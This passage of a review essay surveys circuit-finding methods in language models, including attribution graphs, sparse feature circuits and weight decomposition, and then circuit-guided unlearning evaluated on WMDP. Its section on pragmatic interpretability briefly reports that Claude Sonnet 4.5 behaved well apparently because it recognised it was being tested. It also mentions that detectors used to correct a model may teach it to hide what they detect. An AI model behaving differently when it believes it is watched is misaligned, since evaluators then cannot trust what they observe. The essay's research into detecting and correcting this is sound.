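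A more demanding test is whether the circuit is less confident on prompts that the original model gets wrong, as it should be if it works like the model. The score is the probability that the circuit is less confident on a random prompt the model gets wrong than on a random prompt it gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. The condensed circuits had a median of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the unmodified model, and did better in 10 of 11 settings. This is good evidence that they preserve something about the original model's behavior beyond its usual answers. But the unmodified model's circuits scored 0.981 at their full size, so they are the better choice for someone who only wants to predict errors. The test covered only agreement and induction, partly because the models made too few mistakes on IOI.

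The last check swapped the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. If the model uses the mechanism that Wang and colleagues described, its answer should change in a predictable way. The answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for the larger circuit and 64.5% for the unmodified model. This supports the view that the condensed circuit uses the known mechanism. But the condensed circuit also follows that mechanism more closely than GPT-2 small itself does, so a reader could overestimate how closely the original model follows it.

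The objection matters less if a developer intends to use the trained model, since the circuit then has to describe only that model, but the developer must accept some loss of ability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, and by about 70% in the worst case, even though the method limits the rise to 5% on its own test text. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Each run also shrinks the circuit for only one behaviour, and the other three tasks became no easier to localise. Getting small circuits for many behaviours would therefore mean repeating the training for each.

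## What have circuits contributed to understanding large models?

Most researchers trying to understand large models have left the weights unchanged and looked for better units to build circuits from, instead of retraining the models to shrink their circuits. Layers, attention heads and neurons are poor units because each one serves many unrelated purposes. A head that copies names in one sentence may do something else in the next, so finding it in a circuit doesn't show what it contributes.

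### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, which split an activation x into

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction representing one feature, and each f is that feature's strength on the current input. Most strengths are zero. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the error, the part of the activation that the features don't capture. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variation in its activations.

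"Sparse Feature Circuits" treated each sparse autoencoder feature and each reconstruction error as a node in the graph, then used integrated gradients to estimate which nodes affected the output. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Paid raters also found the features much easier to interpret than neurons. The size comparison overstates the features' advantage, because one error node can carry as much information as a whole layer's output. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

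Marks and colleagues found a circuit small enough to read, but it left out most of the model's behaviour. They studied sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete", and raised the cut-off for including nodes until 86 remained. The features suggested a plausible method in which some detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the end of the clause about the managers, and the model carries the information about the subject forward to that point. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, where 1 would match the full model.

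### Removing a misleading cue

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to fix a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. Their method, SHIFT, finds the circuit behind the classifier's answers, and a person then judges which of the circuit's features are relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero.

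They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In this table, a gender score of 50% means the answers contain no information about gender, and the last column gives the accuracy for the group, out of the four, on which the classifier did worst.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
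| After SHIFT and retraining on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any such data. The researchers could not try SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. They instead used the balanced data to identify the neurons most responsible for detecting gender and ablated those, which worked much less well.

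This is one of the clearest practical results from circuit research, though the model was tiny and gender is an easy cue to recognise. It also used only the list of features in the circuit, not the connections between them.

### How an attribution graph works

In March 2025, Anthropic applied feature circuits to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it was then selling. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network of up to 30 million features that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a "replacement model", which keeps the original attention layers.

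The replacement model is a rough copy. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a set of fairly unpredictable prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for every prompt they study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one.
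2. They fix these patterns in the replacement model and add error nodes for everything the features miss, so that its activations and output match the original's exactly.
3. They draw the attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs.
4. They prune the graph and group similar features by hand.

With the attention patterns fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product. The edge from feature s to feature t is

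A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection. If s has an activation of 3 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, s adds 1.5 to the input of t. The total input of t is the sum of its incoming edges.

Pruning ranks the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths, direct and indirect. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If N is the table of rescaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other is

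N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct connections, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. Suppose X supplies 60% of the output's input and Y supplies 10%, and Y also supplies half of the input of X. The influence of Y is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers also group features by hand.

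### Testing the graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps. The graph showed the two-step route through "Texas" that Amodei described and a parallel shortcut.

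A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

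The swap is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues trust such changes in the output more than changes in other features, because their intervention holds some layers fixed, which guarantees that part of the internal effect will agree with the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues found a less expected method when the same model added 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, and another works out its last digit using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence, keeping the right tens digit but using the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although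 the same logic would predict 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The connections between features had the same general structure across sums of numbers from 0 to 99.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published examples are the successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common those mechanisms are.

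Ameisen and colleagues describe several reasons for failure:

- **Attention:** Fixing the attention patterns means that a graph can't explain why the model attends where it does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the graph showed it copying "B" from the right option but not how it knew which option was right.
- **Errors:** On a disguised request for password-stealing software, which the model refused, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The researchers could not trace what caused the refusal.
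- **Inactive features:** The model has features for being unable to answer, and a familiar name switches them off. A graph shows only active features, so it omits this step unless researchers know to look for it.
- **Overly specific features:** The model completed twelve different prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

The replacement model can also reach the same output as the original model in a different way. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged in later layers. Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On one prompt, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers in a version with separate features for each layer, but the cross-layer version merged these steps.

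Features from separate layers can also be hard to combine into an explanation. In a negative replication on GPT-2 small, researchers applied the method of Marks and colleagues to five prompts, including "Make America Great". The feature with the largest direct effect on the output promoted the word the model predicted in only two of the five cases. When the researchers traced the connections back from those two features, they mostly found features whose meaning was unclear. They concluded that these features can't be chained into a full explanation and that cross-layer features are probably necessary. Five prompts are too few to establish this in general, but they show that a graph of readable features can still fail to explain a model's prediction.

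### Circuit tracing since 2025

Anthropic released open-source tools for making attribution graphs, and other groups soon built their own. A joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath covers work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Researchers reproduced many of the original findings, but mostly in models of 4 billion parameters or fewer, whose behaviour was often less interesting than Haiku's. By the time of the review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features.

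The review compares an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds any two numbers. There is separate evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show a collection of lookup features instead, because training a transcoder preserves information but not its geometric arrangement. Someone who relied on the graphs alone could mistake one regular method for a long list of special cases.

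In 2026, Anthropic also tried attribution graphs while assessing Claude Opus 4.6 for signs of misbehaviour. The system card, a safety report released with the model, lists them among several interpretability methods that Anthropic "experimented with" as practical tools. The others included sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Attribution graphs have therefore been used outside research demonstrations, but this use does not show that they reveal problems simpler methods would miss.

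### A circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues also studied a large model, but kept attention heads and MLP layers as their units. They used Edge Pruning to find out whether CodeLlama-13B solves a task in the same way when it receives instructions as when it receives three worked examples. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". They searched for one circuit with each kind of prompt, then tested both circuits on both kinds:

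| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The two circuits shared 653 edges, about 1,700 times as many as expected by chance, and those edges alone did much better than guessing. The model therefore seems to use largely the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, with some additional parts for each. Researchers can learn this without knowing what any of the edges does.

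Explaining the mechanism was much harder. The search had removed more than 99.9% of the edges, but the circuit was still too large for Bhaskar and colleagues to explain. They interpreted only a small region, centred on two attention heads. One attends from "and" or "or" to what comes just before it. The other attends from the next value to the "and" or "or" and reads the first head's output. The same pattern appears when the earlier part is a long expression in brackets, whose value the model may not have computed yet. They suggest that the model predicts this value and checks it later, but they did not test the idea.

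### Splitting the weights

Transcoders are expensive to train and may not work in the same way as the model they imitate. In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposed taking the units directly from the model's weights. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

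Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit. The column determines which inputs the unit reads, and the row determines which outputs it writes to. Suppose a unit reads two inputs with weights of 1 and −1 and writes to one output with a weight of 2. If the inputs are 3 and 1, its activation is 3 − 1 = 2, and it adds 4 to the output. Older ways of factorising a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, can reproduce W exactly, but they connect each unit to almost every input and output.

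To choose A and B, Yan and colleagues minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the model's own activations h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights. This makes the approximation most accurate for the inputs that the model usually receives. They then rank the units by attribution score and test whether the top ones are sufficient for the task and whether they are necessary.

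They compared the method with transcoders and other alternatives on tasks such as IOI and Greater-Than, matching the methods by how well each preserved the model's predictions. Their method used less than 1% as much data and generally needed fewer connections to reach the same levels of sufficiency and necessity. This held for GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B.

In the larger models, however, they replaced only one MLP matrix, so these circuits cover a small part of the computation. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 small, where they also retrained the nonzero weights to stop errors from building up. The main comparison counts units and connections, but people may be unable to explain a unit even if it has few connections. If people can understand the units, finding circuits in large models would take far fewer resources with this method. It would also cover attention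 matrices, which cross-layer transcoders leave out.

### Pragmatic or ambitious?

Researchers disagree about whether explaining mechanisms in this much detail is worth the effort. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains why his team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. One of his examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. This made the model less likely to treat the evaluation as a test, so they could assess it properly without having to find a circuit.

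Nanda's other example is his team's work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. The team spent months improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but he feels that they learned little from this. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. The features were good at suggesting new explanations, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing concepts the researchers could already name. This agrees with the benchmark result that such features isolate known concepts no better than neurons do. Nanda defines success as progress on a task that researchers can measure now and that resembles one that will matter for safety later.

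Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a broader criticism in a 2025 essay, arguing that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody may be able to explain their workings briefly enough for a person to understand. They would rather study the patterns that represent high-level concepts than build up an explanation from small mechanisms.

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and understanding its mechanism to using a proper debugger, which reveals wrong assumptions all at once. He would measure success with two strict tests:

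- Researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, then replace its real activations with ones predicted from the explanation. The model should work as well as before.
- Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever their account of a circuit implies that the change should make no difference. The output should stay the same.

Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He thinks this leaves room for measurable progress and suggests a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, as a possible milestone. A commenter who supports him adds that using simple detectors to correct a model may train it to hide what they detect, whereas a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. The commenter also thinks ambitious research should be judged by where ten years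 of work could lead.

The evidence so far fits Nanda's position better as an account of what is useful now. The Sacramento swap and the use of a circuit to predict bracket-counting errors improved understanding of models, and condensed circuits can help predict a model's mistakes. But apart from SHIFT, few of these results solved a practical problem, and none shows that a circuit was the best tool. Gao's argument is about future systems, so present results can't refute it.

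### Is search the bottleneck?

The choice of units seems to limit understanding more than the search algorithm does. In the experiment with professors and nurses, researchers used balanced data to identify the neurons most responsible for detecting gender, but ablating them still worked poorly. In CodeLlama-13B, the search found a faithful circuit with about 0.03% of the edges, but its units were heads and layers, and the researchers could explain very few of them. A better algorithm might have found a circuit of 500 edges, but that would still be hard to understand.

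Even with better units, people still have to interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues generally found labels written by people more reliable than automated ones, but the researchers still mislabelled features in arithmetic, where every input and output is known. They first thought a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". Such mistakes are harder to notice with features for something like refusal, which can differ in subtle ways and have no known right answers to check against. Gao and colleagues needed about a day to explain each circuit, even in a model trained to be readable.

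Search still matters when a method leaves out part of the computation, as attribution graphs do with attention. Faster search would also let researchers compare many prompts, which is necessary for turning traces of single runs into general explanations. One question in the joint review is whether language models could take over the labelling, grouping and testing. The review also proposes measuring the benefit directly by giving researchers an unexplained behaviour and timing how long they take to find the right explanation with each tool.

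## What do removal methods guided by circuits achieve?

A developer can remove a capability without explaining what each part of a circuit does. Most research on removal is about unlearning, which means removing knowledge or abilities from an existing model without training a new one.

### How researchers measure removal

An unlearning experiment needs two sets of data. The forget set contains examples on which performance should fall, such as questions about biological weapons. The retain set contains examples on which it should stay the same. A common approach is to train the model to minimise

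(loss on the forget set) + λ · (loss on the retain set)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the desired text, which for the forget set is a replacement answer, such as a refusal. The number λ sets the weight of the retain set.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a widely used test of dangerous knowledge, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Researchers check for side effects of removal with general tests such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and by measuring perplexity on ordinary text.

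Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that existing benchmarks measure unlearning unreliably. A test of forgetting should probe the same fact in many ways, because a model may fail only on the wording used in training. A test of retention should cover far more facts, because everything outside the target should be retained. They also found that better training data substantially improved unlearning methods, so comparing two methods is fair only if both use the same data.

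A wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The model may have learned to refuse, or it may have lost only the part that turns the knowledge into an answer. A relearning test checks for this by training the model briefly after the removal. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) used 100 biology questions from WMDP and up to 100 training steps. If accuracy returns almost at once, the removal probably suppressed the answers without destroying the knowledge. Slow recovery is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because deeply suppressed knowledge could also return slowly. The ideal comparison would be a model that never learned the material and receives the same training.

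### Cutting a few connections

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, searched directly for a cut, a set of edges whose removal stops the behaviour. They drew GPT-2 small as a graph of 158 nodes and 11,611 edges and trained a mask over the edges to minimise

(loss on ordinary text) − α · (loss on toxic text) + (penalty on the number of edges cut)

The toxic text came from the online forum 4chan. The search cut 12 edges when it replaced their values with zeros, and 84 when it replaced them with averages. For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on the same two losses. In this table, toxicity is a classifier's score for the model's output, from 0 to 1, and a lower loss means better predictions.

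| Model | Toxicity after toxic prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 5.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 11.82 | 4.24 | 7.40 |

The 12 cuts had small side effects, raising perplexity on ordinary text by less than 2%. On the prompts that had produced the most toxic output, average toxicity fell from 0.944 to 0.567. But Li and colleagues had defined removal as a high loss on toxic text, and that loss barely changed, so the model could still predict toxic text about as well as before. With 84 edges cut, it predicted toxic text slightly better than before.

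Fine-tuning is a fair baseline because it has the same goal but isn't restricted to a few edges. It removed nearly all the toxicity and did no harm on ordinary text by itself. Cutting edges was clearly better only at keeping the model coherent after a toxic prompt. Li and colleagues did not run a relearning test.

### Switching off a few heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, asked how few attention heads a whole ability depends on. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one separately takes 1,024 runs of a benchmark. They instead switched off random groups of heads and worked out each head's effect from the results. Their model of the results is

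y ≈ β₀ + Φx

where y lists the accuracy in each run, β₀ is the baseline accuracy, Φ records which heads were off in which run, and x lists the unknown effect of each head. With 100 runs and 1,024 unknowns, many values of x would fit. Bair and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to zero. This works if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

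The method treats interactions between heads as noise, but it may still identify some backup heads. Some of the random groups will include both a head and its backup, and the method attributes the drop in accuracy in those runs to both.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 100 runs were enough to find five heads whose removal lowered Llama's score by 48 percentage points. Testing every head once found five whose removal lowered the score by about the same amount. A greedy search, which tests all the heads again after each choice, found five whose removal lowered it by 55 points, but needed 5,120 runs.

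The next table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after zeroing five heads for each ability. The general score averages four benchmarks, including MMLU.

| Ability | Llama 3.1 8B: ability | Llama 3.1 8B: general | Qwen 2.5 7B: ability | Qwen 2.5 7B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | −40.6 | −1.0 | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Code (MBPP) | −11.7 | −0.7 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
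| Swearing | −80.0 | −0.5 | −61.2 | −0.3 |
| Rhyming | −18.3 | −2.7 | −27.7 | −3.6 |

These are large effects for so few parts, and they aren't limited to one dataset, since zeroing the heads found with GSM8K also lowered Llama's accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points. But the heads are not a circuit for maths, because the model did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept them and switched off most of the others. Two of Llama's five heads account for a drop of 35 points, and earlier research had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Zeroing them may therefore stop the model from reading the problem while leaving the rest of its arithmetic intact.

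The search sometimes also returned heads that many abilities share, and the researchers filtered these out. Zeroing one such head in Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points on maths, 63 on code and 38 on the general tests.

The results on WMDP were very different from those for the four abilities in the table. In Llama 3.1 8B, no method of choosing heads lowered the WMDP score by much. In two smaller Llama models, zeroing a single head lowered both WMDP and MMLU scores to about chance but left scores on the other general tests unaffected. Bair and colleagues suggest that this head handles multiple-choice questions about knowledge, whatever the subject. A developer who looked only at WMDP could conclude that the model had lost its dangerous knowledge when it had lost only the ability to answer questions in that format.

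### Sorting the parts before editing them

CLUE, Chen and colleagues' method for separating parts to edit from parts to keep, uses Edge Pruning to find one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set. It then labels the connections in each as AND, OR or ADDER and turns both circuits into logical formulas. Each part gets the value 1 if it should stay unchanged and 0 if training should change it. A satisfiability solver searches for values that make the forget circuit output 0 and the retain circuit output 1, with as few conflicts as possible.

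If the forget circuit needs both A and B, while the retain circuit needs only one of them, the program can mark either part for editing and keep the other. If the forget circuit works with either A or B, and the retain circuit needs both B and C, the program must mark A for editing and C for keeping. B is a conflict because it must be edited to disable the forget circuit but kept to preserve the retain circuit.

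CLUE then fine-tunes the model in two stages. It first trains the parts that only the forget circuit needs, using the forget set alone, and then trains the conflicting parts on both sets. On the forget set, the model learns to give refusals such as "I don't know", so the training rewards suppressing the knowledge even if it remains in the model.

Conflicts were common. With WMDP's cybersecurity questions as the forget set and a single narrow task as the retain set, 32% to 44% of the parts were in conflict, and only 4% to 16% belonged to the forget group. CLUE changed more than half of the model's weights, so its edit was far from small and targeted.

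The following results are for Zephyr-7B on the cybersecurity questions, with Winogrande as the retained task. Winogrande tests whether a model can work out what a word such as "it" refers to. Preference optimisation (PO) applies the same kind of refusal training to all the weights, and WAGLE is an earlier method that chooses weights using gradients.

| Method | Weights changed | WMDP cybersecurity | Winogrande | Average on other tasks |
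|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 55.5% | 72.9% | 62.4% |
| PO | 100% | 31.5% | 56.7% | 36.8% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 29.8% | 86.0% | 44.2% |
| CLUE | 58% | 30.3% | 99.2% | 45.8% |

Winogrande accuracy rose far above its original level because the second stage trains the model on that task, so the retain score reflects new learning as well as preserved ability. The average on other tasks is more informative, and it fell by about 17 points. Across all the WMDP experiments, CLUE left this average between 39% and 50%. CLUE usually did less damage than the other methods, but few developers would accept a loss this large.

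The most useful comparison is with PO, which uses the same refusal training as CLUE but doesn't select parts of the model, although CLUE also divides the training into stages. In that comparison, selection mainly protected other abilities and had little effect on forgetting. When Chen and colleagues used MMLU as the retain set, CLUE caused more forgetting than WAGLE and preserved other abilities about equally well. They did not compare CLUE with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which was introduced with WMDP, or run a relearning test.

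They also varied the size of the circuits. Larger circuits were more faithful and led to more forgetting, but they also let CLUE edit more of the model, so it is unclear whether the greater faithfulness or the extra editing helped. *CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar three-way division to language models that recommend products, for example to remove the influence of one user's purchases.

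### Removing directions instead of parts

If part of a network supports both a dangerous ability and a harmless one, a developer may be able to change only what it does for the dangerous one. Das and Roy's method, LOCUS, attempts this in three stages.

To locate the relevant components, LOCUS pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps activations between them in both directions. This tests how necessary and how sufficient each component is for the right answer. LOCUS searches layers first, then attention and MLP blocks, then single weight matrices, keeping the top 20% at each level.

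**What.** In each selected matrix W, LOCUS compares the inputs from the paired questions and finds the main directions in which they differ. It subtracts any overlap with the directions that harmless data uses. With Q for what remains and λ now for the strength of the edit, the new matrix is

W′ = W(I − λQQᵀ)

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, the hazardous direction is (0.6, 0.8), and harmless data uses the direction (1, 0). Subtracting the overlap from the hazardous direction and rescaling gives Q = (0, 1). At full strength, the edited matrix then treats an input of (3, 2) as (3, 0). Some of the capability may survive because the edit leaves the first number unchanged, and the hazardous direction also uses that number.

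LOCUS then trains the model for 100 steps to do worse on hazardous questions. It removes from each update the directions that would most affect harmless data and restricts the updates to 1% of the weights in the selected matrices. The 1% limit applies only to this stage, because the earlier stage removes directions from the matrices themselves, which can change every weight.

Das and Roy edited three models separately for each WMDP subject. Average accuracy on the target subjects fell from 62.1% to 38.9% in Qwen3-8B, from 58.7% to 39.9% in Gemma-3-4B and from 56.7% to 40.7% in Phi-4-mini. All three final scores were still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

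The edits were very specific to their target subjects. After LOCUS's biology edit, Qwen's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 37.8% on biology but only from 61.7% to 61.2% on cybersecurity and from 59.9% to 59.3% on chemistry. The model could therefore still answer multiple-choice questions, whereas zeroing one head seems to have broken that ability in the small Llama models.

This table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B. Gradient ascent trains all the weights to do worse on the forget set, and gradient difference also trains them to do well on the retain set. The last three columns give accuracy on WMDP biology before and during the relearning test.

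| Method | MMLU | Perplexity | Biology after removal | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.4% | 8.42 | 64.8% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8% | 14.85 | 38.9% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 60.2% | 11.20 | 40.7% | 58.2% | 64.1% |
| Representation-based | 62.5% | 9.85 | 42.3% | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 64.9% | 8.91 | 37.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% |

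LOCUS did the least damage to other abilities, and models treated with it recovered the most slowly. The side effects are reasonably comparable because all the methods reached similar WMDP scores. But relearning restored about three-quarters of the lost biology accuracy in all three models, so Das and Roy describe the result as greater resistance to recovery rather than permanent deletion.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's activations. In the edited layers of Qwen, LOCUS reduced the probe's accuracy from about 76% to 31.5%, while gradient ascent left it at about 68%, so LOCUS disrupted the internal representation much more. But since the model could still relearn so much from 100 questions, a probe's failure is not good evidence that the knowledge is gone.

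The baselines are weaker than they could be. Das and Roy don't identify the representation-based method, and they cite negative preference optimisation, a more stable alternative to gradient ascent, but don't test it. Their summary scores may also be unreliable. They report that Qwen kept 87.4% of its general ability after gradient ascent, but their individual benchmark results average about 79%. This error favours the baseline, so it doesn't explain LOCUS's advantage.

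### Predicting which items resist removal

Unlearning works better on some items than on others, even with the same method and settings. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, tried to predict the difference from circuits. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about invented authors. Their method finds a circuit for each item and compares it with two reference circuits, one from items that are easy to remove and one from items that are hard:

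difficulty = (1 − sₑ) / ((1 − sₑ) + (1 − sₕ))

Here sₑ is an item's similarity to the easy circuit and sₕ is its similarity to the hard one. An item with sₑ = 0.8 and sₕ = 0.6 scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33, so it should be fairly easy to remove.

Cheng and colleagues used the scores to build an easy and a hard forget set, then ran four unlearning methods on each. Their measure of forgetting, where higher is better, was 22.0 before unlearning. Afterward, it averaged 61.1 on the easy set, 57.8 on the benchmark's usual set and 43.7 on the hard set. Unlearning the hard set also caused slightly more damage to the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

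The easy items relied heavily on a few edges, mostly between early and middle MLP layers. The hard items used a wider variety of edges, many of them close to the output. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the hard items have redundant representations spread over many components. This would fit the rule that a cut must include part of every sufficient circuit, but they did not test whether the extra edges were backups.

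The score did not depend on the length of the text, and it changed only moderately when the researchers used a different unlearning loss to choose the reference items. However, choosing those items requires several trial runs of unlearning on the same benchmark. A developer who has already run the trials could rank the items by how well the trials removed them. Circuits would have to predict difficulty better than that ranking to justify the extra computation.

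## Does the location found make removal work better?

Removal methods differ in both where and how they change a model, so comparing whole methods doesn't show how much the location contributes. A direct test is to make the same change in several places and compare the results. These should include randomly chosen parts of the network of the same size as the location found, because training only a small part of a network can limit side effects wherever that part is.

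### Tracing a fact and overwriting it

An influential early test involved editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it. Several editing methods relied on causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose where to edit. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations in one place at a time and measure how much the probability of "Paris" recovers. Earlier work with causal tracing had suggested that models store facts in MLP layers in the middle of the network.

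In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing finds the best layers to edit. For the same facts, they compared how strongly each layer restored the answer in tracing with how well editing that layer's MLP weights worked. The tracing results did not indicate which MLP layer was best to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing suggested that the model did not store the fact. They also tried other goals, such as erasing a fact. Tracing results were related to success for one of these goals, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

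Tracing can be right about the source of a fact even when edits at other layers change the answer, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 6 adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", and nothing else affects the answer. An edit that makes layer 9 add 5 to the logit of "Rome" changes the answer, but layer 6 still adds 3 to "Paris". This may be enough to correct a fact, but it is a weak form of removal, because undoing the change to layer 9 would bring "Paris" back. Hase and colleagues judged edits by the model's answers afterwards, so their result doesn't show whether the location affects how long a removal lasts.

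### Storing a fact and reading it out

*Mechanistic Unlearning* tested this by separating two steps in how a model recalls a fact. When the model reads an athlete's name, early MLP layers look up facts about that person and add them to the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLP layers extract the fact the prompt calls for, such as the athlete's sport, and use it to predict the next word.

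Causal tracing and attribution patching both score a component by its effect on the final output. The researchers call this output tracing and argue that it favours the extraction step. Extraction components act directly on the logits and serve many facts, so each one has a large effect. Lookup is spread over several layers, so each lookup component has a smaller effect. If training disables only the extraction step, the model stops giving the answer in the usual format, but the fact remains in the residual stream, where other components can read it.

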